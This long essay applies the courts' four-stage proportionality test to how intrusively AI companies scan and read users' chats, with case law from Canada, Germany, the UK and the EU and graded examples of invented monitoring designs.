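# Structured proportionality as a way to decide how intrusive AI monitoring and control should be

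## The four-stage test and what it is for

Structured proportionality is a test with four stages, taken in a fixed order, for deciding whether someone with power over other people may restrict those people's rights or interests. Courts in Germany, Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union developed it to judge what governments do, and have applied it to pharmacy licences, drug laws and frozen bank accounts. AI companies now make similar decisions every day about how closely to watch what their models write, what customers do with those models, and what their own employees do.

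Take one such decision. An AI company runs a classifier, a program that sorts conversations by risk, over its users' chats. The classifier flags a conversation in which someone has asked several questions about culturing bacteria, and an employee on the safety team wants to open the whole thing and read it. A reviewer who follows the test would take four questions in turn:

1. Legitimate aim: the measure must pursue a purpose that can justify restricting someone. What is the reading for? Preventing a biological attack would qualify. Finding out which product features biologists like would not.
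2. Suitability: the measure must contribute to its aim in fact. Can an employee who reads the chat tell a student from a would-be attacker, and can she do anything useful with what she learns?
3. Necessity: no less intrusive measure would serve the aim equally well. Would it work just as well to show her only the flagged messages, with the account name hidden?
4. Balancing: the reviewer weighs the benefit gained against the intrusion. Is the gain in safety worth opening a conversation that the user took to be private? Lawyers also call this stage proportionality in the narrow sense, or *stricto sensu*.

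Failure at any stage ends the inquiry. According to *Section 1: Controlling the Oakes Analysis*, an article on the Canadian version of the test, whoever defends the restriction has to show that the answer to every question is yes. A strong case at one stage therefore cannot make up for failure at another. If hiding the account name would work just as well, reading the chat with the name showing is unjustified, however terrible the attack would have been. Only that form of the measure fails, so the company can come back with a narrower version and start again at stage one. Much of the test's practical use lies in this redesign.

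The order also matters because it leaves the most disputable judgement until last, so reviewers make it only for measures that have passed the earlier stages. Suitability is mostly a question of cause and effect, and necessity is mostly a comparison of tools. Only the last stage requires the reviewer to say outright that one value counts for more than another in this case.

### Two questions before stage one

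The four-stage test applies only once someone has established an interference, meaning any effect of a measure that restricts a protected right or interest. Reading a private message is an interference, but a company doesn't need to justify counting how many messages its servers handle per hour, because that restricts nobody. In court, the parties often agree that there was an interference. For example, the UK government froze the worldwide assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British citizen, as part of its sanctions on Russia. In *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), the government accepted that it had interfered with his rights, and the whole argument was about whether the interference was justified.

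The second threshold is that the restriction must rest on a clear rule that people can find. Section 1 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms allows only limits "prescribed by law". According to Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, an official guide to that clause, statutes and regulations can qualify. A government policy can also qualify if the body that made it had the authority to do so, and if the policy sets binding general rules, is precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, and is available to the public. Internal guidelines for officials do not qualify. In 2000 Canada's Supreme Court held that no law authorised customs officers to single out gay and lesbian reading material as they had done, so the government could not try to justify their conduct under Section 1.

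A private company has no legislature, so this requirement translates only loosely. The nearest equivalent to a law is probably a published usage policy or privacy notice in which the company tells users that staff may read flagged conversations, and on what grounds. An unpublished playbook for the safety team would not qualify, even if every decision to read a conversation under it were sensible. It is less clear how precise the published rule has to be. Department of Justice Canada notes that courts only rarely find a provision too vague to count as law, so a line such as "we may review content for safety" might just meet the legal standard, though users would learn very little from it.

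Once the person affected has shown an interference, the burden of justification falls on the party that wants the restriction. In *R. v. Oakes* (1986), the case that gave the Canadian test its name, the Supreme Court of Canada spoke of proof to "a very high degree of probability". The government's guide describes the standard as the ordinary civil one, the balance of probabilities, and adds that courts generally expect cogent and persuasive evidence. The burden decides cases where nobody knows the answer. If a safety team cannot show that reading flagged chats ever stops anything, the reading fails at stage two, and the user does not have to prove that it is useless.

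The Canadian rule has an exception: reason and logic may be enough where scientific evidence is inconclusive, or where it does not exist and nobody could develop it. AI companies that monitor for catastrophes that have never happened will rely heavily on this exception, and a reviewer should first require them to show that the evidence really cannot be obtained.

### Where the test comes from

Proportionality began in the late nineteenth century, when Prussian administrative courts used it to limit the discretion that statutes gave to police officers. After the Second World War, West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court brought it into constitutional law, and the court's Pharmacy judgment of 1958 is usually treated as the landmark. A Bavarian statute allowed a new pharmacy only where there was a public need for it and where it would not undermine the business of nearby pharmacies. The court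 accepted that public health was a weighty aim, but not that keeping newcomers out was needed to protect it, since the state could regulate how pharmacists worked without limiting their number. The judges also graded restrictions on a person's choice of occupation by severity and demanded stronger reasons for the more severe ones.

Canada adopted its Charter in 1982, and four years later the Supreme Court of Canada explained what "demonstrably justified" meant. Grimm (2007) writes in *Proportionality in Canadian and German Constitutional Jurisprudence* that the Court's answer amounted to two requirements, legality and proportionality. Prosecutors had charged David Oakes with possessing a narcotic for the purpose of trafficking. Under the Narcotic Control Act, anyone proved to be in possession had to disprove an intention to traffic, which infringed the presumption of innocence. The Court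 agreed that curbing the drug trade was important enough to limit a right. But it found it irrational to infer from a small amount of a drug that its owner meant to sell it. It struck down the law because it lacked a rational connection, which is the Canadian name for suitability, and did not need to go on to the later stages. Mathen observes in a later article in the *Ottawa Law Review* that rational connection has rarely decided a case since.

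British judges now work with four questions that they trace to *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013). In 2009 the Treasury had ordered the whole British financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian commercial bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The UK Supreme Court set the order aside by five votes to four. The majority held that the risk the Treasury described was a general one in international banking and that comparable banks posed it just as much, so singling out Bank Mellat was arbitrary and out of proportion to any good it could do. The four dissenters reached a different answer to the same questions, finding the order proportionate because they thought the Treasury deserved more room for judgement. The questions are still in use, and UK Human Rights Blog's *Supreme Court upholds sanctions on Eugene Shvidler and Dalston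 Projects* (2025) sets them out as the framework for those sanctions appeals.

In EU law the main text is Article 52(1) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has been binding since 2009. A limit on a Charter right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, be necessary, and genuinely serve either a general interest that the Union recognises or the rights of others. *Preserving Public Values in The Automated State* (Menéndez González and Syrrakos, 2024) gives the usual European formula, which asks whether a measure can achieve a legitimate goal, whether it is necessary, and whether it puts too heavy a burden on the person affected. This formula has three stages instead of four because it includes the legitimate aim in the suitability stage. Canadian lawyers divide nearly the same content into an objective branch and a proportionality branch with three parts.

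| Stage | Canada | United Kingdom | EU three-part version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Pressing and substantial objective | Aim important enough to justify interfering with a right | Part of suitability |
| Suitability | Rational connection | Rational connection | Suitable to attain a legitimate goal |
| Necessity | Minimal impairment | No less intrusive measure that would still achieve the aim | Necessary |
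| Balancing | Final balancing | Fair balance between individual and community | Not excessively burdensome |

Court practice is less tidy than this account of the test suggests. De Hert (2024), in *Proportionality in modern regulatory states confused about priorities*, argues that the four-part version belongs largely to academics, many of them followers of the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy. European judges like its vocabulary but often skip stages, merge them or give themselves leeway, and scholars tend to dismiss such judgments as poorly reasoned. If de Hert is right, a company that takes the four stages seriously is following a stricter procedure than many courts do. That is some reason for caution about claims that the method has been shown to work in court, but not much reason to avoid using it.

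### Cost-benefit analysis and absolute rules

Structured proportionality differs from cost-benefit analysis, in which an analyst adds up all the effects of a measure on everyone and recommends the option with the best total. The two methods can lead to different decisions on the same facts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that letting staff read whole flagged conversations prevents harm worth 10 and causes users a privacy loss worth 4. A tool that hides names and irrelevant passages prevents the same harm and reduces the privacy loss to 1, but costs the company 5 to build and run. The analyst would recommend full reading, which totals 6 (10 − 4), over the tool, which totals 4 (10 − 1 − 5). Under structured proportionality, full reading fails at stage three because the tool is less intrusive and serves the aim equally well.

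The company's expense still matters. Canadian courts consider practical difficulties when they compare alternatives, and a ruinously expensive tool would hardly count as available. But the expense is not just another number to weigh against the user's privacy, and Canada's Supreme Court has traditionally refused to accept cost or administrative convenience alone as a good enough reason to limit a right. Cost-benefit analysis also has no burden of proof. The analyst adds up best estimates of each effect, regardless of who benefits from the uncertainty.

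The two methods are more alike at the fourth stage, because the reviewer then weighs gains against losses. Alexy's weight formula even expresses this weighing as arithmetic, dividing the weighted intrusion by the weighted importance of the aim.

Absolute rules, by contrast, allow no weighing. The European Convention on Human Rights forbids torture without listing any purpose that could excuse it. A company would adopt a similar rule if it promised never to read a certain class of conversation, whatever the classifier flagged. Most European rights are not absolute. Article 8 of the Convention protects private life and correspondence but also specifies when a state may interfere with them, so a proportionality test can apply. As de Hert recounts, the American philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that weighing a person's rights against the general interest was the wrong way to protect them. He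 would have allowed a government to limit an important right only on special grounds, such as preventing a catastrophe or a clear and substantial risk.

### When the test is law and when it is a borrowed method

Constitutional proportionality primarily binds governments. It affects AI companies indirectly when a legislature orders them to monitor people, because the order has to pass the test. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that required telecoms companies to store records of everybody's communications, ruling that it interfered with privacy more than was strictly necessary. A law requiring chatbot providers to scan every conversation would face the same scrutiny.

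Data protection law binds companies directly. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also covers foreign firms that offer services to people in the EU, a company may collect only the personal data that its purpose requires. Menéndez González and Syrrakos describe this principle, known as data minimisation, as a clear expression of proportionality. A company that relies on its "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for reading chats must have such an interest, need the data to pursue it, and check that the user's own interests do not override it. These requirements are close to the four-stage test. Before starting high-risk processing, the company must also assess in writing whether the processing is necessary and proportionate.

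The European Court of Human Rights has pushed national courts the same way in employment cases. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's messages and dismissed him. The court found that Romania had failed to protect the engineer's privacy because its judges had not properly examined whether the employer had warned him or could have used a less intrusive method.

Elsewhere the method is mostly voluntary. The US Bill of Rights contains no general limitation clause and restrains governments, not companies. American judges work largely with other doctrines, though Jackson, writing in the *Yale Law Journal*, notes that Justice Stephen Breyer has suggested examining the proportionality of government regulation in more areas. An American court is unlikely to apply the four stages to a San Francisco company because its staff read a customer's chat. If the company applies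 them anyway, it judges its own measures, without the outsider who can reject them and who makes the original test much of what it is. In *Shvidler* the UK Supreme Court insisted that a court must decide for itself whether a measure is proportionate, and may not merely check that the minister reasoned properly.

Menéndez González and Syrrakos give an example of the harm that trusting a private firm's own assessment can cause. Britain's Home Office relied on an American test provider's voice-recognition technology to identify people who had cheated in English exams, without directly examining whether the technology was suitable. They write that thousands of people were wrongly deported as a result.

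How much of this is law and how much is borrowed from law depends on what the company monitors. Output monitoring is automated or human checking of what a model writes or does, including its written reasoning. Data protection law applies to it mainly when the text contains information about identifiable people. Misuse monitoring examines users' activity to find attempts to cause harm with a model, so the GDPR clearly applies when the users are European. An insider-threat programme is an organisation's measures to prevent or detect theft, sabotage or leaks by its own staff, and in Europe both employment law and data protection law apply to it.

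## Describing the measure and grading how intrusive it is

"Monitoring" is too coarse a thing to put through the test. A company that monitors chats for signs of biological weapons work might run a program that checks each message and keeps no record. It might also employ a dozen people who read conversations and telephone the police. Any single verdict on "monitoring" will be wrong for one of these. So before stage one, somebody has to write down what the company actually does. Chat scanning usually has five parts:

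- Collection: the company obtains a message.
- Storage: it keeps the message, or something derived from it, for a time.
- Automated scanning: software examines the message.
- Human reading: an employee or contractor looks at it.
- Action: the company does something about the user, such as a warning, a ban or a referral, which is a report to the police or another authority.

Each part can pass or fail separately. Scanning may pass while storage fails because nobody can say what the second year of records is for. Collection is rarely controversial for chatbots, since a company has to receive a message to answer it. Zero data retention covers only storage. The provider promises not to keep prompts or responses after processing a request, but software may still scan the message during processing.

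Judges have had to divide surveillance into steps in much the same way. The European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) concerned bulk interception of cross-border communications by British intelligence agencies. The court described four steps: interception and initial storage, automated searching, examination by an analyst, and later storage, use and sharing. It held that the right to privacy applied at every step, rejecting the government's argument that the only meaningful interference came when the agencies selected a communication for examination. It also found that the interference grew as the process went on. Intercepting messages and immediately discarding some of them was not particularly significant, whereas the need for safeguards was greatest once an analyst examined the content. The court therefore required an assessment of necessity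 and proportionality at each step.

Lawyers still disagree about whether a later step is a new interference or a deeper version of the first. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) points out that the court's earlier ruling in the same case had treated access to the data as a separate interference. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court likewise counts cross-checking and later use of data from police number-plate cameras as further interferences. The disagreement matters little for a company, because the later step needs its own justification on either view.

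Grading each part of a measure separately can also understate how intrusive the whole is. Several mild tools may use each other's outputs and together reveal far more than any of them does alone. A reviewer who has graded the parts should therefore also assess what they make possible in combination.

### Two official lists of factors

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the authority that the European Commission must consult on draft EU laws affecting personal data. The EDPS (2019) wrote its proportionality guidelines for the people who draft and scrutinise those laws, and drew them from European court judgments and the opinions of data protection authorities. A drafter who follows them examines:

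- the scope of the interference: how many people it affects, including people who are not its targets
- its extent: how much information the authorities collect and for how long
- its intrusiveness: whether the activity is confidential, whether the measure builds profiles of people, and whether automated decisions have a margin of error
- any effect on vulnerable people, or on other rights such as free expression.

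The second list comes from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at Britain's Alan Turing Institute. *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023) sets out a framework for intelligence and police agencies that run automated analysis on data they already hold. The framework draws on a literature review and on interviews and focus groups with 14 officials and lawyers, who also worked through three fictional scenarios. Its questions fall into six groups: datasets, results, human inspection, tool design, data management, and timelines and resources. Examples include whether an agency could use less data, when a person first looks at intermediate results, and whether one tool's output goes straight into another.

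The EDPS and Janjeva and colleagues both make clear that neither list produces a verdict. The EDPS factors have the firmer basis because most of them come from court cases, though nearly all those cases were about governments. The British questions are closer to the practical details of AI tools, but they rest on a small sample, mostly of people who carry out monitoring or advise on it. Janjeva and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and recommend regular surveys of what the public finds intrusive.

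The Technology Advisory Panel of Britain's surveillance watchdog, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), has published two shorter aids. The *Proportionality aide memoire* (2022) marks with a star the factors that usually carry more weight, including the sensitivity of the data and whether people or machines inspect it. The *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025) arranges similar questions by the stages of an AI model's life, including whether more intrusion during training could mean less in operation. Calder chaired the panel when she co-wrote the 2023 framework, so these aids do not independently confirm it.

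Janjeva and colleagues include the urgency and gravity of the threat among their factors for grading intrusiveness, while the EDPS assesses the importance of the aim in a separate step. The EDPS approach is better for grading because it avoids counting the threat twice. Otherwise, a serious threat could lower the intrusiveness grade for reading someone's chats and then count again at the balancing stage.

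### What makes a part more intrusive

Sensitivity depends on what someone could learn from the data, which is not always obvious from its type. The EDPS contrasts two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018), police looking for a stolen phone wanted the names of people whose SIM cards had been active in it over 12 days. The court held that this was not a serious interference, since the names alone revealed nothing about anyone's calls or movements. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the law made telecoms companies keep everybody's traffic and location data, but not the content of calls. The court called that particularly serious because the records could reveal a person's habits, movements and relationships. By the same reasoning, the name on a flagged account is less sensitive than a year's log of when its owner used a chatbot and on what topics.

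The number of people affected is more controversial. Janjeva and colleagues discuss Mr Bridges's challenge to the use of live facial recognition by South Wales Police. He argued that the judges should have considered everyone else whose face the cameras had scanned. The Court of Appeal held in 2020 that the effect on each person was negligible and that a negligible effect does not become weightier because others share it: "It is not a question of simple multiplication." Critics reply that such a system puts whole crowds under surveillance, which no individual's complaint can reflect. The EDPS accepts that a measure can have a minor impact on each individual and a significant one on society. Unlike a court hearing one man's complaint, a company writing a policy decides for all its users at once, so it should take their number into account.

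It should also count how many of those people have done nothing to attract suspicion. In its number-plate decision, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the interference was more serious because the cameras captured an indefinite number of drivers who had given no grounds for a check. One government lawyer told Janjeva and colleagues nearly the opposite, that singling out one person for intensive scrutiny needs a stronger justification than bulk data that staff may never look at. The two positions are compatible if the reviewer grades each part of the measure separately. The reviewer can then give the most weight to lack of suspicion when grading scanning and storage, which reach everyone, and to depth of scrutiny when grading human reading.

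Secrecy makes monitoring more intrusive because people who don't know what a company records may come to feel that it is always watching. The Court of Justice relied on this reasoning in *Tele2*. How long records are kept matters for a similar reason. Advocate General Cruz Villalón, advising the same court on the telecoms records directive it struck down in 2014, thought people experience records kept for months as part of their present life and records kept for years as memory. He found no sufficient justification for keeping them for more than a year.

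The remaining factors concern what happens after the scan. The more people have access, the more likely it is that someone recognises a user or leaks a chat. A wrong flag does a user little harm if it leads only to a second look, but it may do great harm if it leads to a police visit. In its opinion on a proposed EU-Canada agreement on airline passenger data, the Court of Justice was concerned that an automated risk check with a significant margin of error could expose many harmless travellers to further scrutiny. Redress limits how long a mistaken ban does damage, though it does not make reading a message less intrusive. For bulk interception, the European Court of Human Rights required that anyone who suspects the state has intercepted their messages can seek a remedy from an independent body that gives reasons and can issue binding orders. The nearest company equivalent would be an appeal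 to someone outside the team that imposed the ban.

### Whether a machine reading a message intrudes less than a person

Companies often defend scanning messages by saying that no human sees them. This defence has some merit, because a person who reads a chat can recognise a neighbour, form an opinion of her and remember it later. One lawyer interviewed by Janjeva and colleagues accepted that selection by machine invades privacy, but thought it important that at first nothing reaches "human consciousness". Software can also reduce how much people need to read.

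In 2008 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that a number-plate check did not interfere with a driver's rights if it found no match and the police deleted the data immediately and without trace. *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018) reversed this by five votes to two. The court now regards the check as an interference with every driver's rights, though a much lighter one when it takes seconds and nobody learns of the data. An exception remains where a system incidentally records third parties in whose data the authorities have no interest, and deletes the data at once. A chat scanner is closer to the number-plate camera than to this exception, because the company intends to check every conversation.

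Opponents think the distinction between human and machine scrutiny is mostly irrelevant. A Google executive once defended the automated scanning of Gmail by comparing it to being seen naked by one's dog. The book extract published as Science Friday's *The Problem With Computer Surveillance* rejects the comparison, which is a poor one because a dog keeps no records and cannot alert anybody. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, also denies that who or what does the scrutinising is the most important question. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that the need for human labour has always limited mass spying, and that AI removes this limit because it can summarise millions of conversations and sort them by topic.

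The two sides seem to be thinking partly of different machines. A number-plate check returns a match or no match, and the system can then delete the data. A language model can write a paragraph about a user's health, politics and state of mind, which staff can search later and which contains roughly what a human reader would have learned. So automated scanning deserves a lighter grade only when it leaves no record of people it does not flag and its output reveals little about them. If it produces a description of each user, the reviewer should grade it as though a person had read the chats.

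Human review can also protect users, and the EDPS suggests human verification as a safeguard for fully automated measures. An employee who checks a flagged message intrudes on its author but may prevent a mistaken ban. When each part of the measure is graded separately, this check raises the grade for human reading and lowers the grade for action.

### Light, moderate and serious

A reviewer needs grades that two people would usually agree on when given the same facts. The EDPS's *Guidance for co-legislators on key elements of legislative proposals* (2025) offers a shortcut based on European data protection authorities' nine criteria for high-risk processing, which include systematic monitoring, large scale, scoring and sensitive data. In most cases, a measure that meets two or more of them is probably a serious interference. Almost any chat scanning by a large AI company would meet two,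 even if the software deleted everything within seconds. The shortcut is a reasonable way to flag serious measures, but it cannot distinguish a careful version of a measure from a careless one, and the EDPS warns against applying the guidance mechanically.

Three grades defined by observable features work better for that purpose:

- Light: nobody learns anything private about an identifiable user, no identifiable record outlasts the check, and any effect on the user is small and visible, such as a blocked answer or a warning.
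- Moderate: a person sees a limited extract, or the company keeps identifiable records of limited content for up to a year, or the user suffers a setback that the company can fully reverse. The company has told users about the practice, and they can challenge it.
- Serious: someone could form a detailed picture of a user's private life, or identifiable records last longer than a year, or the consequence is hard to undo, or the practice is secret and nobody can challenge it. One of these is enough.

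In a borderline case, the higher grade applies if the part reaches many people under no suspicion, or children, patients or others who are especially vulnerable. The one-year limit is partly arbitrary, although Cruz Villalón's opinion gives it some support. The grades cover only intrusion on people, and leave aside whether a model has interests of its own. They rank intrusions without measuring how far apart they are, although Alexy's weight formula assigns numbers to the grades. Some of the people Janjeva and colleagues interviewed feared that a mathematical approach would give false confidence, especially in the middle of the range.

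The table grades five versions of an invented measure that scans chats for biological weapons work. It leaves out collection, which is the same in all five. In all but the last version, the company has published what it does and users can complain.

| Version | Storage | Automated scanning | Human reading | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Software scores each message, blocks risky answers and keeps nothing | None | Light | None | Light: blocked answer |
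| 2. The company keeps flagged messages for 30 days; a reviewer sees only those, with the account name hidden, and can send a warning | Moderate | Light | Moderate | Light: warning |
| 3. The company keeps flagged conversations for 30 days; a reviewer reads each one in full under the user's name and can suspend the account, subject to appeal | Moderate | Light | Serious | Moderate: reversible suspension |
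| 4. A language model keeps a running summary of every user's interests and mood for two years; no employee opens it | Serious | Serious | None | None |
| 5. Software secretly refers flagged users to the police, with no check by staff and no appeal; the company keeps no copy | None | Serious | None by staff | Serious: referral |

Storage in the third version is a borderline case, and a reviewer should grade it as serious if the flagged conversations tend to be long and personal. The fourth version is serious even though nobody at the company reads the conversations. The fifth may use the same software as the first, but its scanning is graded as more intrusive because it is secret. A part graded as serious can still be justified, but it needs a much better reason, and the company should carefully consider the version one row up.

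### Two common errors

The most common error is to grade the whole measure by its mildest part. A company running the fifth version could truthfully say that its scanning is automatic and that it stores nothing, and a hurried reviewer might grade the measure as light. The German court's reasoning doesn't support that grade, because fast deletion reduced the interference only for drivers whose plates did not match. Grading the whole measure by its worst part is also a mistake, because a company might then abandon a harmless scan when it only needed to drop the referrals.

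The other error is to leave out third parties. Users paste in emails from colleagues, describe a sister's illness and upload group chats, and the other people involved never accepted the company's terms. British officials call the intrusion on these people collateral intrusion. Under their guidance on requests for communications data, which the EDPS quotes, applicants should state what collateral intrusion may occur and how the period requested affects it. On its own form, a safety team could include a line for third parties next to each part. In the second version, that line would probably lead to a change, because hiding the account name protects the user but not the sister.

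## Stages one and two: the aim, and whether the measure serves it

After a reviewer has described and graded each part of a measure, the company has to state what the measure is for. In court, measures rarely fail at this stage. Judges are "almost always willing" to find a legitimate aim such as national security or crime prevention, according to *Legal Constraints*, a chapter on surveillance law. An AI company will find it just as easy to name a legitimate aim. The wording of the aim deserves more attention than the aim itself, because the reviewer will judge the measure against that wording in every later stage. Bigenwald (1994), in *L'évaluation des objectifs législatifs en vertu de l'article premier de la Charte*, found that this stage had almost no immediate effect in Canadian cases but was tactically important, since many judges seemed to frame the objective with the final result in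 mind.

### Stating the aim precisely enough to test

The Supreme Court of Canada's *RJR MacDonald Inc. v. Canada Attorney General* (1995) concerned a statute that banned tobacco advertising, kept tobacco trade marks off other products and required unattributed health warnings. Justice McLachlin, who wrote the leading opinion, held that the advertising ban's aim was to stop advertising from persuading people in Canada to use tobacco, not the government's wider aim of protecting Canadians from the health risks of tobacco. She warned that a court that states an objective too broadly may exaggerate its importance and compromise the analysis. For the same reason, she defended the trial judge, who had called much of the expert evidence on tobacco and health irrelevant because it described the harm that tobacco does in general rather than the harm that this law was meant to address. The narrower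 aim was less weighty but still important enough to pass.

For an AI company, the equivalent of "protect Canadians from tobacco" is "safety". Suppose a company gives safety as its reason for having staff read flagged chats. At stage two, almost anything the staff find counts as a success, including a user who swears at the model or asks how to pick a lock. At stage three, no narrower tool can do as well as full reading, because the part the tool hides might always contain something relevant to safety. At stage four, the company can count preventing a biological attack as a benefit, even if its staff mostly find insults.

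Now suppose the aim is to detect attempts to obtain help with a biological weapon. If staff read conversations and find only insults, the reading fails at stage two. A tool that shows staff only the passages about biology might work as well as full reading, so the company has to compare the two at stage three. At stage four, it can count only the reduction in biological risk from the reading as a benefit.

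A usable statement of the aim covers the harm, the conduct the company is looking for, the service it will examine, and what staff will do when they find something. One example is "detect attempts by users of the chat app to obtain help with making or releasing a biological weapon, early enough for staff to withhold the help and close the account." The company can quickly check a draft by trying to think of an alarming conversation that falls outside it. If nobody can think of one, the draft is still too vague. A threat to shoot a colleague falls outside the example above. If the company wants to catch such threats as well, it needs a second aim, and the measure has to pass again under that aim.

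European law demands similar precision from governments. Kuhlmann writes in *Government Use of Facial Recognition Technologies under European Law* that a general clause allowing officials to process personal data in the public interest is not enough for facial recognition. She cites the Court of Appeal's ruling against South Wales Police, in which the court faulted the rules for not making clear whom officers could put on a watchlist or where they could use the cameras. A chat scanner's nearest equivalent to a watchlist is the set of topics it flags.

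How precisely the aim must be stated also depends on how much the measure intrudes. *Data retention unconstitutional in its present form* (2010), a judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, concerned a law that made telecoms companies keep everybody's connection records for six months. The court held that the more serious the interference from storage, the more narrowly the legislature must define the permitted uses of the data. For criminal investigations, it required a definitive list of serious offences. By the same reasoning, "detect serious misuse" might be precise enough for software that scores messages and keeps nothing, but not for staff who read whole conversations with the user's name attached.

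An aim can also be too narrow. "To read in full the chats that the classifier flags" just describes the measure, so the measure serves it by definition and no alternative could. The aim should describe a result in the world that another measure might also achieve.

### Mixed motives

A company that scans for biological weapons work may also want to limit its liability if a user hurts someone, tell reporters how many accounts it has banned, and collect conversations for training. These other motives do not make the aim illegitimate, because a scan that prevents attacks does so whatever else the company hoped to gain. But the motives influence how the company designs the measure. The Federal Constitutional Court raised a similar concern about data security at telecoms companies, which store records under pressure to make a profit and cut costs, and have limited incentives to protect them. It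 therefore refused to let the companies set the security standard.

The reviewer should look for features that the stated aim cannot explain. A company that fears lawsuits has reason to keep records proving that somebody looked, and perhaps to report too many people to the police. One that wants good publicity has reason to ban many users, even for trivial violations, and one that needs training data has reason to store ordinary chats for a long time. If a weapons scan keeps unflagged chats for two years, the storage probably serves some other purpose, which the company has to state and defend separately. Training better models may well be a legitimate aim, but the importance of preventing an epidemic does not justify storing chats for it.

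Liability is the hardest motive to separate out, because the company may be liable for the harm it says it wants to prevent. A reviewer could ask whether the company would keep the feature if nobody could sue it.

### Using stored data for a new purpose

Stored chats often outlast the reason for storing them. For example, a safety team might keep flagged messages about bacteria for a month. During that time, the marketing team asks what biologists use the model for, the engineers ask for examples to improve the classifier, and the security team wants to check whether an employee has been discussing company secrets.

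The Federal Constitutional Court's rules for telecoms records are a good starting point for handling such requests. The state may never store personal data for indefinite or not yet determinable purposes. An authority that obtains records must analyse them without delay and delete whatever is irrelevant. Changing the purpose requires its own legal basis, and an authority may pass records on only for tasks that would have justified direct access to them. It must also document the transfer, and the data must carry a label telling later users that it came from blanket storage.

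A company can test a new use by asking whether it could have collected these chats for that purpose in the first place. The answer is no for the marketing team. It may be yes for the engineers, since a better classifier serves the original aim, but their work would extend the storage period and show the messages to more people, so somebody has to assess it. The security team has a different aim and should start again at stage one. Labeling each stored message with the reason the company kept it takes little effort and makes these limits much easier to enforce.

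Justice Eichberger of the Federal Constitutional Court dissented partly on this point. He thought the legislature did not have to settle the permitted uses in detail when it ordered the storage, because any legislature that later authorised access would have to respect proportionality. That may be reasonable for a federal state, but in a company the people who hold the data are often the ones who want to reuse it, which is a good reason to settle the uses at the start.

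### How much the measure must contribute

Courts ask for little at stage two. The Federal Constitutional Court requires only that a measure make its goal easier to attain, not that it succeed in every case. The EU's Court of Justice gives lawmakers wide discretion and, as Kuhlmann explains, finds a measure unsuitable only if it is manifestly inappropriate. It accepted fingerprints in passports as a way to prevent illegal entry despite a considerable error rate.

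The most useful precedent for chat scanning is the Court of Justice's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). Under an EU directive, airlines hand over booking data, and computers check every passenger against police databases and criteria meant to indicate terrorism or serious crime. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found that at least five out of six people the computers flagged were false matches. The court still held the system suitable because it had already identified passengers who posed a risk, but added that suitability "essentially depends" on staff checking the matches properly.

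Five false matches in six do not show that the analysis is unsuitable, although EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, argued in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* that they should be ample evidence of this. If very few passengers are dangerous, one correct match in six is a high yield, and a system can help to catch criminals even if it places an unacceptable burden on everybody else. In Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023), Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula make the better criticism that the court never said how many false matches would be too many.

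There is a good case for requiring a company to give a stronger justification when the intrusion is serious. Judges leave lawmakers a wide margin partly because lawmakers are elected, and a company's safety team is not. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, add that a legitimate purpose cannot make up for missing evidence. They argue that when a benefit depends on a conclusion about a person, such as that she is trying to build a weapon, the benefit should count only as far as the evidence supports that conclusion.

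The main objection is that requiring a more intrusive measure to contribute more to the aim brings the balancing of stage four into stage two. McLachlin criticised a similar move in the tobacco case, where a colleague had used the importance of the law to justify demanding less proof at the necessity stage. She added, though, that it might not matter much where the balancing took place.

A company can avoid most of this problem by requiring every measure to meet the same threshold, some real contribution to the aim, and requiring stronger proof for more serious interferences. For a light interference, a plausible explanation of how the measure would work might be enough. For a moderate one, the company should have test results. For a serious one, it should have results from actual use or, if the measure is new, from a limited trial with a fixed end date. This is stricter than Canadian law,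 which applies the balance of probabilities at every stage, but a company reviewing its own measure usually doesn't hear from the other side, as a Canadian judge does.

The reviewer must still record how much the measure contributes to its aim, because stage four uses that information. SURVEILLE, a European research project, scored each surveillance technology on how much it contributed to its aim and compared this with a score for intrusion. Its *D4.10 Synthesis report from WP4* also treats the usefulness score as showing that a legitimate aim exists. A reviewer should not copy that step, because a tool can serve an illegitimate aim very well.

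### What counts as evidence

The tobacco case shows that a measure can pass stage two without good data. The only direct evidence that advertising bans reduce smoking was a report comparing 33 countries and an expert who vouched for it, and the trial judge rejected both for serious flaws in method. McLachlin still accepted the link, relying on common sense and on a tobacco company's own market research, which had recommended advertising to recruit new smokers. But she found it hard to imagine how a tobacco logo on a cigarette lighter would make anyone smoke more, so the ban on putting logos on other products failed at stage two.

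AI companies can usually do better than common sense, because a detector is fairly easy to test. Biologists can write conversations in which someone seeks help with a weapon, including some where the request is well disguised, and engineers can mix these with harmless chats and count how many of each the detector flags. The detector's sensitivity is the share of dangerous chats it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless chats it flags.

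A small test can give a badly wrong estimate of the false-positive rate. Suppose a detector flags none of 1,000 harmless test chats. The true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 false flags in 10 million chats. To measure a rate near 0.1% with any precision, the company needs at least tens of thousands of harmless chats.

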